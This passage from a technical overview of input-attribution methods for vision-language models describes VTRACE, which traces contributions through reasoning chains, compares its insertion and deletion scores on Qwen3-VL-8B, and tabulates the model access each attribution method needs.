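Answers that contain written reasoning create a further difficulty. An image patch may affect an early sentence, which then affects the answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, published in September 2026, present a method called VTRACE that follows such chains. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies the attention weight by the source token's value vector, after subtracting the average for its modality. It then measures how well the result lines up with the attention layer's total update to the receiving token. This gives a matrix W of direct contributions, scaled so that its largest entry is 1.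 The sum over all chains is

R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to a reasoning token, which contributes 1 to the answer. The patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. In one picture of an officer, the decisive patch showing his cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution and second when VTRACE counted every chain.

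VTRACE still needs some input masking to measure the image's total contribution. It blanks out the image, the text and then both, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the response's log probability between image and text.

Yuan and colleagues generated one response per question and kept it fixed. They sorted the input tokens by importance into at most 20 groups. For the deletion test, they removed the groups one after another, blurring image regions and replacing question tokens with padding, and measured the probability of the original response after each step. For the insertion test, they restored the groups in the same order. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on three of the six benchmarks, with image and text tokens ranked together. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

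| Method | MMStar: insertion | Deletion | MMMU: insertion | Deletion | MathVerse: insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.371 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.315 | 0.383 | 0.330 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.241 | 0.513 | 0.342 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 | 0.629 | 0.178 | 0.568 | 0.241 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 | 0.660 | 0.159 | 0.606 | 0.187 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and FlashTrace follows a limited number of reasoning steps. VTRACE follows every chain, which accounts for most of its advantage. Without this, its average insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the Shapley adjustment lowered the score only to 0.602.

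ReAGent, the only method in the comparison that relies on perturbing inputs, did badly. Its scores on the two tests differ by only about 0.05, and a random ranking should score about the same on both, because restoring a random half of the tokens leaves the same kind of input as deleting a random half. But ReAGent was designed for language models, and the comparison did not include LIME or SHAP, so this result is weak evidence about masking image regions in general.

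VTRACE computes most of its ranking from internal states, which makes the deletion test less circular than it is for LIME. But the test removes inputs, so it can check only their ranking. A method that traced entirely different chains through the reasoning would get the same score if it ranked the patches and words in the same order.

### Access to the model

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
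| LIME-style regression | The ability to change the input and score the output |
| Blanking out encoded tokens | The text encoder's output vectors, and the ability to replace them |
| DAAM | The attention weights from a normal run |
| Attention knockout, AtMan | The ability to change attention scores during a run |
| GLIMPSE | The attention weights and their gradients |
| VTRACE | Attention weights, value vectors and other internal states, and the probability of a given response |

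Shen calls GLIMPSE model-agnostic because it works with many vision-language models, but users of closed commercial services can normally measure only removal effects.

With an open model, the two kinds of test complement each other. In "a pool by a table", deleting "table" shows whether the word is responsible for the billiard table. Encoding the full prompt and then blanking out only the vector for "table" shows whether the image generator still depends on that vector. If deleting the word removes the billiard table but blanking out its vector does not, the information reached the picture through another token.
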